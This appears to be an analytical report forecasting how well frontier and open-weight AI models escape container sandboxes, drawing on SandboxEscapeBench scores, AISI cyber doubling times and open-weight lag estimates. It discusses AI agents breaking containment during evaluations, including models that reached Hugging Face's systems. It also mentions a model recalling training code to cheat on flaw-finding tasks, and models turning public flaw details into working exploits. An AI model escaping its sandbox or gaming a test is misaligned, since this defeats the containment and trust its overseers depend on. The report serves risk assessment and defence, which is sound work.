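
Opus 4.5 had 44 successes and 40 failures, so its odds of success were 1.1 and its log-odds 0.10. Mythos Preview had 76 successes and 14 failures, so its odds were 5.4 and its log-odds 1.69. The log-odds rose by 1.60 in 134 days, which means the odds doubled about every 58 days. The table extends this linear trend in log-odds to earlier and later dates.

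| Date | Model | Observed rate | Log-odds on the line | Rate on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 49% | −1.20 | 23% |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 52% | 0.10 | 52% |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.69 | 84% |
| 19 August 2026 | No published score | – | 3.29 | 96% |

The line is off by 26 percentage points for GPT-5. The small number of runs makes the line uncertain, with a 95% range of 11 to 43% on that date, but GPT-5's result is outside that range, so the error is unlikely to be due to chance.

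Part of the error comes from pooling two kinds of task. All three models escaped in nearly every run against misconfigurations, which make up 44% of the tasks, so GPT-5 could not have scored as low as 23% overall. All of the improvement was on known vulnerabilities, where the success rate rose from 10% for GPT-5 to 13% for Opus 4.5 and 74% for Mythos Preview. Extending a line through the last two rates back to GPT-5's release date gives about 1%, which is still too low. The rate changed little between August and November 2025 and then rose sharply by April, though the larger token budget explains an unknown part of that rise.

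The forecast depends on which two points the line is drawn through. A forecaster who had used GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in December 2025 would have made the opposite mistake, predicting 56% for 7 April 2026, far below Mythos Preview's 84%.

The forward projection of 96% would mean about 87 successes in 90 runs. If the log-odds rose twice as fast, the model would succeed in about 89. Ninety runs are too few to distinguish these results, so even a new score close to 96% would not confirm the trend line. The line also doesn't account for why Mythos Preview failed. All 14 of its failures involved a crash, so a later model could reach 96% only by crashing its environment much less often, which can't be predicted from its release date.

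The projection describes the best model available at each date. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scored 64%.

### Doubling times for other cyber tasks

AISI has published a longer series of estimates of the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate is 16 minutes of an expert's time. If this length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

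In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. In May AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also gave every model the same 2.5 million tokens per task, so the trend doesn't reflect larger token budgets. Comparing the two rounds of SandboxEscapeBench, however, mixes the effects of better models and larger budgets.

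Other testers have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 cyber tasks and ten professional security experts, and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 10.5-hour tasks with a 50% success rate when given ten million tokens, compared with 3.1-hour tasks when given two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain of that size would take about ten months, so a trend is hard to interpret unless the token budget stays fixed.

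AISI can no longer measure the strongest models well. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. AISI can therefore say that both models were above the trend, but not by how much.

These doubling times can't be converted into escape rates. Mythos Preview always solved AISI's longest tasks, yet it succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs at level 4 of SandboxEscapeBench, which experts estimate would take a professional an hour or less.

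### A jump or a faster trend

In May, AISI left open whether the two models' results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. If the trend is now faster, operators should expect another advance of the same size sooner.

Epoch AI makes the most detailed case for a jump. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. SandboxEscapeBench is not part of the index, but its results are compatible with a jump by one model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had odds of 1.9, and Mythos Preview had odds of 5.4 about two months later. Both had a budget of 100 million tokens. The rise between them is steeper than the line from Opus 4.5, so unequal budgets can't be the whole explanation.

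Epoch AI limits its claim to exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws, because companies also spent much more on looking for them after its release. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench are already public, so a large improvement in exploit development would raise scores there more than it would raise the risk to a patched container.

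Marchand and colleagues favour the other interpretation, describing the speed at which Mythos Preview saturated their benchmark as consistent with the acceleration that METR and AISI had documented. Newer results support their view. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

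Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network. The institute now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Few forecasters have better access to the models than AISI, so its failed prediction is a reason to be cautious about any forecast here.

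The December result makes it less likely that the earlier jump in general cyber skill was a one-off, since another company's models made a second large advance within the year. It does not establish a new doubling time, because a network that one model always solves and its predecessor never solves provides only one threshold, which models could pass narrowly or by a wide margin. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a flaw in the test also helped the models, as an error in a router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

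Progress in between was uneven. Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. A smooth curve through the best models may therefore describe a year of progress reasonably well but predict the next release poorly. Neither interpretation can be tested for container escape itself until someone publishes scores for models released after April.

### Documented weaknesses in later models

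The safest extrapolation is that later frontier models will also escape through publicly known weaknesses. For misconfigurations, this requires almost no extrapolation, because the best models already succeeded in nearly every run in 2025. For known vulnerabilities, all four models in the second round did much better than any model in the first.

The forecast that later models will escape through known flaws is sound for the strongest models and most flaws, but it is not reliable for predicting whether a particular model will escape through a particular flaw. GPT-5.2 scored far below GPT-5, so a newer model from the same company can do worse, and only Mythos Preview solved the two level 4 tasks.

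How recently a flaw became public also matters. The flaws in SandboxEscapeBench are old enough for models to remember from training, and memory can contribute a lot to success. Irregular reviewed successful attempts by GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of these successes. Such recall also helps attackers, but not with flaws that became public after the model's training.

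An experiment by Anthropic suggests that models can turn public information about software flaws into working exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how the company gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public details of a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for about $20. This is only one case, and it involves a browser, but if models can do the same with new kernel and runtime flaws, operators will have less time to install patches before agents can exploit those flaws.

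### Patched containers and virtual machines

The benchmark scores don't extend to containers with careful settings and current patches, where an agent would need a zero-day.

Suppose a share m of an operator's containers is misconfigured, and a strong model escapes from nearly all of those and from a share z of the rest. Its overall escape rate is then about m + (1 − m)z, which is about 5% if m is 5% and z is zero. The benchmark measures neither m nor z, and a model's score could improve from 84% to 96% without either changing.

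In the one reported test of a patched sandbox, an early Mythos Preview found no new exploit, but the test is too old and described in too little detail to show that z is still close to zero. Since then, the Astra models have got through a network that had no planted route. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. But they were attacking Windows services over a network, not the kernel beneath a container. The machines also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly inside virtual machines. The result weakens the assumption that agents succeed only where testers have left an opening, but it doesn't provide an escape rate for containers.

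Edera, which sells container isolation, reports in its *Container Escape Benchmark* that it ran every SandboxEscapeBench scenario against its own product and recorded no escapes from a properly configured deployment. This is expected, because the attacks were designed for a different, weaker kind of barrier. The result is useful evidence that the known routes are closed, but an agent with a large budget and instructions to attack the product itself would be a much harder test. An independent team would also have less stake in the outcome.

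No published series of escape rates exists for virtual machines that is comparable to SandboxEscapeBench. The trend for containers can't be applied to them either, because escaping a hypervisor requires exploiting different flaws from escaping a shared kernel. The advice to run an agent's container inside a virtual machine is based on the barrier's design and the history of attacks by people. Nobody has measured how much longer the barrier will hold against new models.

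### Unprompted escape in deployment

Estimating how many unprompted escapes will occur requires at least four numbers: the number of working sessions (N), the share of sessions in which the agent tries to break out (a), the share of those attempts that take place in a container with a usable weakness (w), and the success rate in such containers (s). The expected count is N × a × w × s. SandboxEscapeBench provides evidence only about s.

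Further increases in s, the share of escape attempts that succeed, would have little effect on the expected number of escapes. The rise from 52% to 84% multiplies that number by 1.6, and a further rise to 100% would multiply it by only 1.2. Nobody knows whether agents in ordinary work try to escape in one session in a thousand or one in ten million, and the expected number of escapes would be ten thousand times higher at the first rate than at the second.

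The success rate can't be used to predict how often models will try to escape. AISI's study of cheating found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it breaks the rules. A stronger model might try to escape more often because it finds more opportunities, or less often because it can finish more of its work by permitted means or because its developer has trained it better.

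InfoQ (2026) calls the year's breaches during evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic part of an industry-wide trend. These breaches show that containment has failed repeatedly during tests, but they can't establish that the rate is rising, because the number of agents at work also grew and companies may have become more willing to disclose incidents. InfoQ also reports that the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were working on the ExploitGym benchmark. Those models had been told to attack something, so their breach, like the o1-preview incident, is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work.

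### When open-weight models might reach these scores

Open-weight models should be considered separately because nobody can withdraw them after release. The only ones with SandboxEscapeBench scores are two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which each scored 16%. Any estimate for newer open-weight models has to be based on their general cybersecurity skill.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI measured the lag by identifying the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, a lag of four months, but matched only Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, a lag of nearly seven months.

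An open-weight model that escapes in about 84% of runs would arrive between August and November 2026 if it follows Mythos Preview's announcement by 4 to 7 months. The 2025 lag would put it between October 2026 and February 2027. Open-weight models could probably escape misconfigured containers reliably sooner, since Opus 4.5 never failed at those escapes and GLM-5.2 had roughly caught up with it by June.

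The estimate for the full score is weak, mainly because, as AISI warns, the measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI calculates, and open-weight developers keep to the trend, they would need those seven months on top of the usual lag, which would move the estimate to between March and June 2027.

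Results from models released since then give mixed evidence about the lag. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, released in July, could not exploit any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.3, released in August, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, which would put the lag at about four months. But Mythos Preview's 14% success rate in that comparison is about half of what Lee and Brumley's results imply, so the near tie may depend on the test settings.

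The same model lags by more time on broader measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long operations than to missing knowledge. If that is right, open-weight models should catch up first on short escapes and last on those that need many steps.

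An attacker could make up for some of a cheaper model's lower reliability by making more attempts. AISI estimates that a network attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would therefore cost as much as one with Opus.

Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that open-weight models may reach a level comparable to that of the Astra models in 2027. For container escape, a direct measurement would be better than any of these estimates, and many research groups could make one because both GLM-5.3 and the 18 SandboxEscapeBench tasks are available to download.
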